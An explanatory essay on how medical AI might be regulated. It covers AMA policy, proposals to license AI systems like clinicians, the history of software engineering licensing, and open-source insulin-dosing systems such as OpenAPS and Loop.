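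Critics emphasise that the reform also reduced the supply of physicians, from about 146 per 100,000 Americans in 1910 to about 125 in 1930. Flexner had wanted a reduction because he thought the country had too many badly trained doctors. But the closures fell heavily on schools that admitted students whom others would not. Five of the seven Black medical schools had closed by 1923, when most of the remaining schools admitted few or no Black students.

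In *The A.M.A. and the Supply of Physicians* (1970), the economist Reuben Kessel objected instead that Flexner had judged schools by their facilities and entrance rules without measuring how well their graduates treated patients. A cheaper school that trained competent doctors in a different way would have failed the inspection. The same objection applies to a rule that excludes an AI system because it did not attend medical school.

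The figures fit both readings. Flexner's report gets more credit and blame than it deserves, because the number of medical schools had already been falling for several years as states raised their requirements. Death rates fell after the reform, but cleaner water and better food were also saving lives, so the trend alone cannot show how much the better training helped.

### What the AMA asked for in 2026

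The AMA has made its case on AI mostly in terms of patient safety. In December 2025 its chief executive, physician John Whyte, said that too much regulation would discourage action and too little could harm patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI is 'happening now'*. Over the next year, the AMA became more specific about the limits it wanted.

Its first detailed requests were about chatbots that people use for mental health support. On April 22, 2026, Whyte wrote to the leaders of the AI and digital health caucuses in Congress. Medical Economics listed what the AMA wanted:

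- Chatbots would have to disclose that they are machines and whether a clinician is overseeing the conversation. None could pose as a licensed clinician, and the FTC could penalise deception.
- The law would prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions. A product that crossed that line would trigger FDA review, even if it carried a disclaimer.
- Chatbots would have to detect signs of suicidal thinking and direct users to help. Developers would monitor their products after release and report serious incidents.
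- Congress would discourage advertising inside these chatbots and ban it for minors.
- Companies would face limits on how long they keep sensitive conversations, and would need safeguards on AI that can act in a user's email or calendar.

Most of these measures would do little for psychiatrists' incomes. Referring suicidal users to a crisis line, for example, makes a chatbot safer whether or not it competes with physicians. The limit on diagnosis, however, would protect patients from bad advice and also protect psychiatrists from a competitor. Much would depend on whether a chatbot shown to diagnose reliably could get FDA clearance or would remain prohibited.

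In June, the AMA's House of Delegates, the assembly that sets its policy, adopted the principle that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", according to the AMA's announcement. The delegates also opposed letting AI replace physician review when insurers decide whether to cover treatment. They called for insurers to disclose the logic and data behind refusals, and for regular audits, with extra ones after a significant change to a model. Physicians and patients share an interest here, since a refusal can leave the patient without a treatment and the physician without a fee.

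The August framework on the physician's role, which the AMA wrote with the Digital Medicine Society, was more flexible about who does what. The two groups had met in May to work out physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" (Digital Medicine Society, 2026). The finished text names five enduring responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and looking after the responsible use of technology, according to Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The aim was "not to preserve every task physicians perform today" (Advisory Board, 2026). But the AMA's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role* still reserves leadership for physicians, who "lead the evolution of clinical practice" while technology companies "build the capabilities".

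In October the AMA published a governance framework for agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own, such as ordering a test, reading the result and changing a prescription. Bruce (2026) reported for Becker's Hospital Review that the AMA wants evidence to be required before such systems are given clinical authority. The AMA also published frameworks on liability and generative AI that month, and in the latter it called for the FDA to base its oversight on risk. Under that approach, software that drafts a letter would face lighter rules than software that chooses a drug. Comments on the FDA's August discussion paper were due by October 19.

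The firmest policy came in November, when the AMA took the position that AI cannot hold a physician's licence and announced that it was drawing "a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. California's practice act already reserves licences for natural persons, so the policy changes nothing there. It matters more where lawmakers are considering proposals to license AI.

These positions favour a great deal of medical AI. The AMA supports software that informs a physician's decision, and its standing policy also supports paying for AI. It rejects AI that makes the decision itself, poses as a clinician or replaces a physician's review of an insurer's refusal. Physicians have been willing to use AI too. In an AMA survey, 72% said they used it in clinical practice in 2026, up from 48% a year earlier.

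The October and November positions are harder to reconcile. If AI can earn authority through evidence, a system with an excellent record should eventually be able to act without a physician checking each case. But the June principle rules out autonomous decision-makers, with no exception for good results. One way to reconcile the positions is to treat all of an AI system's authority as delegated by a physician, who may delegate more as the evidence improves. The AMA's own billing categories allow for this, since the highest describes software that starts treatment automatically while a physician oversees the results.

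### Must a physician review every case?

Arrow's argument shows that someone competent must answer for the quality of care, but not that this has to be a physician, or that the physician has to look at each case. In hospital laboratories, machines already analyse blood samples by the thousand, and a director answers for their accuracy by testing the equipment and investigating errors. Federal rules allow suitably qualified scientists without a medical degree to direct even laboratories that do complex tests.

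The reasons for involving a clinician are also stronger in some cases than in others. A physician who sees the patient may hear a cough, but one who approves prescription renewals from a list on a screen will not. A rule that requires only a signature can therefore keep the physician's fee in place while removing much of the protection for patients.

A more radical objection appeared in *JAMA*, the AMA's journal, the same week as the August framework. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and co-authors argued that keeping physicians involved may make care worse. They think AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five kinds of work, which Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) lists as gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic disease. They expect AI that works better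 without a physician to be ready for some of this work by 2030. They also warn that physicians who rely on AI will lose skills and become worse at catching its mistakes.

In reply, Whyte told Owens that running a diagnostic test does not by itself amount to practising medicine. This is a fair answer to the laboratory comparison, because a physician still decides what to do about the potassium level a blood analyser measures. It is less convincing against Emanuel and colleagues, whose list of tasks includes recommending the treatment.

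The profession has a better reply for software that converses. The AMA told Congress that existing rules suit products that stay the same, whereas a chatbot can drift from casual conversation to something close to therapy within one session. A regulator who tested the chatbot beforehand may not have tested the conversation a particular patient has with it. Checking a sample of last month's cases would reveal the problem only after patients had been harmed.

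How much physician oversight is justified depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often a reviewer notices and how bad the mistakes are. Suppose the blood-pressure program mishandles 20 renewals in every 10,000, and physicians who check them all catch half. If each check takes $10 of a physician's time, preventing those ten mistakes costs $100,000, or $10,000 each. That is cheap for preventing an injury to a fetus but expensive for preventing a day of dizziness. If the physicians also wrongly refuse one sound renewal in every thousand, about ten patients go without a drug they need, which could cancel the benefit.

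These numbers are invented, but they suggest why the profession's case is strongest for new systems. At first nobody knows which renewals will go wrong, so physicians can't safely skip reviewing any of them. Once a program has a long record, a clinic could send a physician only the risky cases, such as patients who might be pregnant, and check a sample of the rest. Some physicians are already considering review after the fact. A resolution submitted in April to the AMA's section for hospital medical staff proposed regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review outcomes for every patient whose care had involved AI recommendations. Such meetings would also produce the evidence that could justify giving an AI system more authority under the AMA's October standard.

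## The case for licensing AI systems the way clinicians are licensed

Some physicians and health policy scholars propose licensing AI systems as medical practitioners. Like a new doctor, an AI system would pass examinations and work under supervision before receiving a licence. The licence would cover particular tasks, and if the system performed well, it could take on more tasks or work with less supervision.

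In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025), Bressman, Shachar and Stern propose licensing AI systems the way clinicians are licensed. They compare today's worries about AI, such as invented facts and declining performance, with the worries about quack remedies and uneven training that prompted states to license physicians in the late 19th century.

### Why device review suits chatbots badly

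The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions. A company can test such a tool on old scans with known diagnoses. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, has no fixed task and can answer a question about a rash, suggest an antibiotic dose and write a letter to the patient. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, who published a similar proposal, think nobody could test every possible exchange before release.

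Developers also update these models often, and an update can shift a model's answers away from the task the FDA approved, as Medscape noted in *Should the FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools for Doctors?* (2025). For a single product, one company may build the model, another may adapt it to medicine and a third may supply plug-ins, and it is unclear which should answer to the regulator.

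Much of this software avoids device review. Companies describe nearly all AI platforms as decision support for clinicians, according to Medscape. Congress exempted some such software from device review in 2016. Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, said doctors already use these tools widely while the tools are "skirting any actual regulatory oversight".

Device review also happens mostly before a product goes on sale. If officials see that as their only real chance to stop a bad product, they will tend to refuse approval. Hospitals and boards reassess doctors throughout their careers, and RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, argues for overseeing clinical AI similarly. Regulators could approve products sooner if they could easily withdraw approval later.

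### What the licence would cover

The table follows the comparison that Bressman and colleagues drew up, as Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, reproduced it.

| Stage | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Degree, national examinations and supervised training | Tests of defined skills, then a supervised pilot at an accredited health system |
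| Scope of practice | Approved services and degree of autonomy | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy |
| Hospital approval | Privileges for particular procedures | Local privileges, which the hospital can revoke |
| Continuing checks | Further education and periodic tests | Yearly retests and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Fine, retraining, suspension or loss of licence | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension or loss of licence |

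Ideally, a new federal board would run the system. The FDA could still assess products before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. According to Trang (2025) in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, the developer would get a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would specify what the model may do. The blood-pressure program, for example, might be allowed to renew a prescription but not to start one.

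This works well for a model with many uses, because each function can have its own level of supervision. It works less well for the other two problems. A licence for the base model does not determine who is responsible for a fault that a second company introduced while adapting it. A yearly retest would miss a bad update released in March and replaced in June, unless every major update required a new test.

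### From the examination to the clinic

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, *JAMA*, April 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. It starts from the shortage of clinicians. Alon Bergman told Penn LDI that AI can help existing doctors see more patients, but that this could never make up for a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. Only AI that handles some cases with little or no supervision would add capacity.

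Bergman gave the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI system would get permission to work there in four steps:

1. It takes all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and any relevant specialty examination. It must score at or above the median of recent human test-takers.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, much as a resident does. Clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately with a set number of patients.
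3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The licence expires after a year or two, and the regulator monitors the system in the meantime.

The first step is stricter for the AI than for a person, because human candidates who score below the median can still become doctors if they pass.

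Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department to certify these systems. Developers would fund it through fees, as companies partly fund the FDA. The office would set its standards with help from the specialty boards, the Joint Commission (which inspects hospitals) and the council that accredits residencies. Developers could consult the office before applying.

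Certification would bind the states, so Bergman wants a statute. An act of Congress can override state law, but an executive order cannot. States would stop testing whether an AI system is competent but would keep their rules on scope of practice, supervision and insurance coverage. A state could therefore accept that a system is competent and still require a physician to sign every prescription.

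Bergman and Bressman both expect health systems to do their own checks as well. Bergman cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Bergman said it shows that good results reported by the vendor do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

### Bills in Congress and the states

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), now before the U.S. Congress, is much shorter than either proposal. It would allow an AI system to qualify under federal law as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state authorised the system and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill requires no examination or supervised period. It also provides no money and creates no federal programme, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*.

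Even if the bill passed, the blood-pressure program still could not issue a renewal in California, because the state allows only people to practice medicine. The bill would remove a federal obstacle only in states that had already removed their own obstacles.

David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. By April 2026 it had no cosponsors and the committee had taken no recorded action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

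The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for the states. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes the September version, under which a state would license a company to provide care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a person reviewing each case. The company would first get a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

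If the state failed to decide within 90 days, the bill would automatically grant the provisional licence on the basis of the company's sworn statement. An AI system could therefore treat patients before anyone outside the company had tested it. Bergman and colleagues would require the examination and the supervised period first.

### Would a medical examination find a model's faults?

Someone who can answer hard questions about kidney drugs can almost certainly notice that a patient is confused, so examiners can take such basic skills for granted in a person. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist in Alberta, told Medscape that AI models think nothing like people, so they need tests designed for them. McCoy describes a "fragile frontier", where a model does extremely well on one test and fails badly on another.

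Models that excel in medical examinations are much worse at expressing uncertainty or asking for help when they should, according to the STAT opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*. This weakness matters especially in a clinic without doctors, such as Bergman's rural clinic, which would depend on the AI to recognise a serious case and refer it to a human.

Supporters can reply that the examination is only the first step and that its content can change. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA's August discussion paper floated a "board exam" that would also cover safety behaviour, such as passing a problem to a human. The supervised period would then show how the system behaves with real patients.

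How much clinicians can learn from reviewing a model's first cases depends on how many they review. Suppose the model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in every 5,000 cases. Clinicians who review its first 1,000 cases have an 82% chance of never seeing the mistake. For a 95% chance of seeing it, they would have to review about 15,000 cases. At five minutes each, that is 1,250 hours, or less than a year's work for one physician. This would be cheap for a system that will treat patients nationwide, but very expensive if every rural clinic had to repeat it, and a clinic with no doctors would have to find reviewers elsewhere.

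### One model in every clinic

A flawed model would make the same mistake in every clinic that used it. Chevon Rariy, who sits on an FDA advisory committee, told Craven that badly designed AI could amplify existing inequities "at scale". Rariy supports oversight modelled on clinicians' training, but thinks it is unrealistic to ask exhausted physicians to check every output.

The same uniformity makes a fault easier to find if somebody collects the reports. Suppose 1,000 clinics each use a model for 5,000 cases a year, and it injures one patient in every 5,000. Each clinic sees about one injury a year and may put it down to bad luck. A national office that received every report would have about 19 after a week, and a single decision could stop the model everywhere. No medical board can correct a mistake that quickly when a thousand physicians make it separately.

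Stopping the model would also end care in every clinic that relied on it. If patients there had no doctor to go back to, the office might hesitate to suspend the licence even with good reason. Suspending it would be easier if clinics had a second model from another company in reserve.

### Disciplining software

Bihorac objects that a licence under the Cicero bill would bind a company instead of a person, while software made the decisions. The company would have to name a physician as medical director, but under the bill the director would not be automatically liable for what the AI does. A patient could not ask anyone to explain a decision person to person.

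The penalties Bressman and colleagues list would work by putting pressure on a model's developer, which would lose money if the model lost its licence. Probation would have no effect on the model itself. States already license organisations such as hospitals and pharmacies, and can close them. But the penalties would have to carry over to the developer's later models, or it could retire a model with a bad record and apply again under a new name. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models, which would help only if it also identified the developers.

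*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products. They would set technical and ethical standards together and police themselves, as physicians do. The profession could then discipline individual engineers, and an engineer who risked losing a licence could refuse an order to release an unsafe product. But a large team builds each model, so it may be impossible to trace a wrong dose to one engineer's decision.

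### Who would control the licences

If medical boards ran the licensing, their physician members could use it to keep AI out. In March 2026 a member of the AMA's section for private practices submitted a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), that asked for model legislation to stop the FSMB, the boards' association, from enabling licences for AI "providers". Only the member boards issue licences, as the FSMB's lawyer Brad Sherman explained in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. But the FSMB runs the USMLE, so it would be involved in the first test that Bergman and colleagues propose.

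The plan limits physicians' discretion by moving certification to a federal office and tying the pass mark to human scores. Physicians would still influence the supervised period, because the specialty boards and the council that accredits residencies would help set the standards.

The Cicero bill addresses the same fear much more aggressively. Its August version opens with a finding that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents (Cicero Institute, *AI Clinical Services Act*, 2026). Under the September version, no other licensing board could restrict the use of licensed AI services, and any rule that materially narrowed what those services may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. Bihorac points out that these provisions, along with a cap on some damages, serve the economic interests of AI companies. The bill would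 weaken physicians' control over the rules and make it hard for anyone to tighten them after something went wrong.

Medical boards may also lack the expertise to license AI. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an editorial published alongside Bressman and colleagues' article. They think boards are well placed to license clinicians but doubt that anyone has yet shown how a board could acquire the knowledge to license AI. The FSMB set up a working group in May 2026 to draft guidance on AI that acts with little or no physician supervision.

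The AMA opposes giving AI a physician's licence, but its position is closer to these proposals than that suggests. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA's October framework uses the word "licensure" for AI but explains in a footnote that this means permission to work "in a defined clinical capacity", not to practise medicine. This definition also makes the framework easier to reconcile with the policy the AMA adopted in November. Bergman and colleagues' licence would also cover a defined scope, but they disagree with the AMA over whether the AI may ever make the decision itself. Emanuel expects some doctors to lose work as a result of the change, and told Axios there will be "some displacement, absolutely" (*AI doctors without guardrails*, 2026).

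### Supporters who disagree with each other

Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel wrote the *JAMA* proposal together but disagree about where medicine is heading. Wachter has argued that the best care will come from physicians using AI, and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Emanuel and other co-authors reject this view and argue that keeping physicians involved may make care worse. Both can support a licence because it requires a system to be good enough, even if better care is available.

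Supporters also disagree about the role of states. Bressman and colleagues would let state medical boards discipline AI, while Bergman wants states to leave questions of competence to the federal government. Utah has instead allowed a company to test AI prescription renewals in a regulatory sandbox. Bressman favours licensing AI but is wary of this trial because, as an article shared by Penn LDI argues, it could give a machine authority that people earn through years of training and testing. Bressman told Penn LDI that states experimenting with licences should set clear standards and not let developers "set the terms".

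The proposal also divides critics of the medical profession. Friedman wanted to abolish medical licences. The Cicero Institute shares his suspicion of physicians but would create a new kind of licence. So would the *Clinical AI Services Act* from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws. A licence would give AI companies a clear right to treat patients, and ALEC's version also provides for payment from state funds. But Friedman's objection would apply to these companies too. Once licensed, they would have a reason to want harder tests and higher fees for newcomers, and programmers who give their models away would have no income from them to pay those fees.

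## The case for open release, and how far software is a fair comparison

Some people would require no licence for medical AI and release it the way programmers release open-source software. Developers would publish a program while it still had faults, users would find and repair them, and a good reputation would bring in more users. Eric Raymond, an open-source advocate, summarised the reasoning in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

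The first argument for open release in medicine is that patients stay ill while a company prepares its application, and nobody counts them as harmed by the delay. An official examiner also sees only the cases that somebody thought to test, whereas thousands of users soon run into unusual ones. If the code is public, a patient with the right skills can check it instead of trusting the maker, and can fix a fault without asking anyone. People with type 1 diabetes began to act on these ideas in 2013 under the slogan "We are not waiting". They thought manufacturers were far too slow, according to the user guide to AAPS, one of the programs that came out of the movement.

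### Why programmers have no licensing body

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering and set the terms for a licence. Speed, who had directed the board, explained the rules in *What Do You Mean I Can’t Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999). No examination existed yet, so applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of experience (or 12 if they had an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers.

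The rules covered only part of the industry. Software for power systems or for electrical and mechanical devices counted as engineering. Accounting software did not, and its author only had to avoid the word "engineer". The law also exempted people who worked full-time on their employer's products. According to Speed, a freelance consultant who wrote the code for an insulin pump would have needed a licence, but the pump maker's full-time staff would not.

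The Texas board had asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, to help with an examination. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 it also left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. According to *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (Communications of the ACM, 2002), candidates would have had to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers need. The public would also have taken a licence as a promise of reliable software, which the council thought nobody could yet make.

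*Not Now, Not Like This*, an earlier statement in Communications of the ACM, was blunter. The ACM's advisers had concluded that no test could show that a person would never write a dangerous program. Programming had nothing like a building code to test people on. The Texas scheme would do little for safety because it would mostly affect consultants. Several council members also worried that engineering bodies, whose traditional fields were attracting fewer people, saw programmers as a new source of fees.

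Friedman claimed that the pressure for a licensing law always comes from members of the occupation. Here it came from a related, established profession, and the programmers' own society refused to support it. But Friedman would have shared the suspicion about fees.

NCEES, the national council that sets engineering examinations, first offered one in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and 19 registered for April 2018. The council ended it after the April 2019 sitting because so few people took it. The Texas board and three engineering societies had developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

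Programmers did not seek the licence because employers did not ask for it. Four years after Texas introduced it, two sceptical professors wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". None of their students had asked about it. In Britain, software engineers had been able to become chartered engineers for almost a decade by 1999, but a consultant writing alongside Speed reported that few did, because job advertisements listed particular programming languages instead.

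The Rice professors also explained that the market managed without a licence because most independent developers sell to companies, which can tell a professional from a charlatan. By Arrow's test of how hard it is for people to choose unaided, the case for licensing is weak in programming, where a company can set a trial task and check the result, and strong in medicine. The history of programming therefore gives little reason to think that medicine could drop its licences. But the ACM's doubt about testing does apply to proposals to examine AI.

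### Insulin systems that patients built

The best test so far of open release in medicine is a group of programs that control insulin pumps. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys over years, while too much can cause a seizure within hours, or death. A pump delivers a steady trickle, called the basal rate, and larger doses at meals, called boluses. A sensor under the skin reports the glucose level every five minutes.

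Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote a program that connected an older pump to a sensor. They published the code in 2015, before any company sold such a system, according to The Hospitalist (2022). They called it OpenAPS, for open artificial pancreas system.

Every five minutes the program collects the latest glucose reading and the pump's record of recent insulin. The OpenAPS reference design predicts where the patient's glucose will end up with this formula:

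eventual glucose = current glucose − (sensitivity × insulin on board)

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose. Insulin on board is the amount still active in the body. Suppose a patient has a glucose level of 180 mg/dL, a sensitivity of 40 and one unit on board, so her predicted level is 140. If her target is 110, she needs another 0.75 units to lower it the remaining 30. The program delivers the extra insulin by raising her basal rate for half an hour. If her normal rate is 1 unit an hour, the temporary rate is 2.5.

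If a failing sensor wrongly reports 300, the same calculation gives a rate of 8.5 units an hour, which would be dangerous. But the program cannot exceed the lowest of three limits: the pump's own maximum, four times the current scheduled rate, and three times the highest scheduled rate of the day. For this patient, the lowest is 3 units an hour. Half an hour at that rate adds one unit to her usual dose, which she can counteract by eating something sweet. If the sensor stayed wrong, the program would keep adding insulin, so a separate setting limits how much can build up. That setting starts at zero, so a new user's system can do little more than withhold insulin until the user raises it.

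The first version set temporary basal rates and gave no boluses. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not the number, so a bug that repeated a bolus command could have killed someone. Repeating a basal command only makes the same rate last a little longer. If the program crashes, the temporary rate runs out and the pump returns to its normal schedule. A later version can give tiny boluses around meals, each no more than a third of the insulin it calculates is needed.

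Loop, an iPhone app that Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers created in 2015, does a similar job. The first pumps it could control were Medtronic models that accepted unsecured radio commands, so its early users depended on a security weakness.

None of these programs started out as AI in the current sense. The designers of OpenAPS avoided machine learning so that patients and clinicians could follow the reasoning behind each dose, and they say the basic method would fit on a postcard.

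### Why users had to build the systems themselves

Patients cannot get AAPS, which runs the OpenAPS method on Android phones, from Google's app store. According to the AAPS guide, users must build the app from source code "for legal reasons", since no regulator anywhere has approved it, and they are conducting a medical experiment on themselves when they use it. The volunteers publish code and instructions, and each patient turns them into a working medical device and takes full responsibility for the results. If the volunteers handed out a finished app for dosing insulin, they would look much more like a company selling an unapproved device.

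Building the app mostly takes patience. *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open Source AID Systems*, from ADCES, an association of diabetes educators, says that users follow step-by-step instructions and don't need advanced coding skills. It puts the number of users worldwide in the tens of thousands.

The volunteers also wrote a kind of qualifying course. New AAPS users begin by giving insulin themselves, then let the app suspend insulin when glucose is falling too low, and only later let it raise the dose. They must complete a set of objectives at each stage. The course tests patients rather than programmers, which makes sense because patients choose the settings.

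Healio's *As DIY ‘loopers’ reinvent artificial pancreas, endocrinologists confront safety, liability concerns* (2018) described specialists who were uneasy about patients using these systems and worried about their own legal position. By 2022, an international group of health professionals recommended that clinicians support patients who chose open-source systems. This is weak evidence about whether physicians protect their incomes, because patients with type 1 diabetes already adjusted their own insulin and doctors had no per-dose fee to lose.

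### What happened to the people who used them

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). It assigned 44 patients to a version of AAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor without the open-source system. The patients were aged 7 to 70, and about half were children. Over 24 weeks, time in range (the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL) rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the AAPS group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours 21 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

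Lewis helped run this trial of a method she had helped invent, though the glucose figures came from sensors rather than personal judgment. The trial also compared the open-source system with less automated treatment, so it could not show whether patients would have done as well with a commercial system. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, using the records of young people in British Columbia. Glucose control was similar with open-source systems and one commercial system, but families had chosen which to use, and the more confident ones may have chosen to build their own.

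Patients in a trial get help from the trial team that they may not find online. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the conditions of open release by following 558 Americans who started Loop on their own or with the community's guides. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. They reported 18.7 severe episodes of low glucose per 100 person-years, compared with a rate of 181 in the three months before the study.

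The real fall in severe episodes was probably smaller than reported. People reported the earlier episodes from memory, some may have turned to Loop after an unusually bad few months, and the study had no control group. The researchers also excluded 241 of the 799 new users who enrolled, nearly always because they supplied too little data, and some of them may have given up early. The users were also not typical patients. About 85% came from households with a university degree, and 70% of those who gave their income had at least $100,000 a year.

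In May 2019 the FDA warned people against building their own insulin-dosing systems after one user was seriously harmed by an accidental, non-fatal insulin overdose, according to Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019). The patient was also using an unauthorised device that turned the sensor's signal into a glucose value with its own algorithm, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) reported. An error in that value would have carried into the dosing calculation, however carefully the volunteers had written the dosing software. A single report is little evidence of how often such overdoses happen, especially since a homemade system has no manufacturer to make the injury reports the FDA requires.

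### How Loop became an approved product

Tidepool, a non-profit organisation in California, announced in 2018 that it would seek FDA clearance for Loop. RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689* records that the agency received the application on December 17, 2020 and cleared Tidepool Loop 767 days later, on January 23, 2023. The route Tidepool used requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case a system called Control-IQ.

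Tidepool's main clinical evidence came from people who had been using the homemade version without supervision. Open release had produced evidence on a scale that companies usually have to pay for. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, 872 people began the study, which Lum and colleagues also reported on. Only 175 were at least six years old, used the right types of insulin and almost always kept to settings the new product would allow. Their time in range rose from 62% to 70%.

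The FDA's process added many safeguards to the volunteers' work. Tidepool limited the settings that users could choose and watched 51 people use the app under simulated conditions. Outside testers tried to break into the app, and the developers ran more than 2,900 automated tests on each new version. Tidepool also gave the FDA a list of every software component in the app, including the open-source ones. Patients need a prescription, and a clinician has to choose their initial settings.

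The FDA also reviewed Tidepool's procedures for connecting new pumps and sensors. If Tidepool follows them, it can add a device without another application. This partly answers the complaint that device review cannot keep up with software updates, although a major change would still need a new submission.

Tidepool then had a cleared app but still needed a pump that the FDA had cleared for use with other companies' software. Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their plans for one in 2023, and Insulet, another manufacturer, was putting its resources into its own automated system, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. The first pump to use the software, Sequel's twiist, went on sale in July 2025 (HCPLive, 2025). By then, ten years had passed since the first version of Loop. Patients had spent about two and a half of those years waiting for a pump, longer than the FDA had taken to review the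 app, and medical boards had no part in that delay.

### Open-weight medical models

Google has released MedGemma, a family of medical models that developers can download and adapt. Golden and Pilgrim (2025), in *MedGemma*, gave efficiency and privacy among their reasons for open health models. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patients' records don't have to leave the building. The current versions have 4 billion or 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and most can interpret images as well as text. Google warns that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade".

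Anyone who can legally enter a contract may use the models, and the user does not have to be a clinician. But Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) attach conditions:

- People who pass on a model, or their own version of it, must seek a health regulator's authorisation where the law requires one.
- They must bind the next user to the same restrictions.
- Nobody may use a model in a way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device.
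- Google can end the agreement if it thinks a regulator is likely to do so, and the user must then delete every copy.

An open-source licence allows any use, so these terms make MedGemma open-weight, not open-source. They also leave the regulatory work to whoever builds a product. A start-up that turned MedGemma into a chest X-ray reader would need FDA clearance like any other company. A Californian physician could use the model only as a tool. Regulators would probably never notice someone who ran it at home on their own scan.

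MedGemma is harder for users to repair than OpenAPS. A programmer can find the line of OpenAPS code that sets the maximum dose and correct it, but nobody can find the cause of a missed fracture by reading MedGemma's 27 billion parameters. Developers can train the model further on fractures, but this may change its answers about something else, so they have to retest the whole model.

Open release does help with that testing. A hospital that downloads a copy can test that version and keep it for years without a company changing it, and outside researchers can examine the same version.

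### Where medicine differs from software

The table compares an ordinary open-source program, such as a photo editor, with a homemade insulin system and an AI system that reads chest X-rays.

| | Photo editor | Homemade insulin system | AI that reads X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | The person who installed it | The patient who built it, or a child whose parent did | A patient who did not choose it |
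| Can anyone undo an error? | Usually, from a backup | Often, with sugar, if someone notices in time | Often not, if a cancer has spread |
| How soon does it show? | At once, or within days | Within minutes or hours | After months or years |
| Can the user judge quality? | Yes, by looking at the pictures | Largely, from glucose readings | Not from one result |
| Does a fix reach everyone? | Only people who install it | Only people who rebuild the app | Yes, if one company runs it, but downloaded copies stay as they are |

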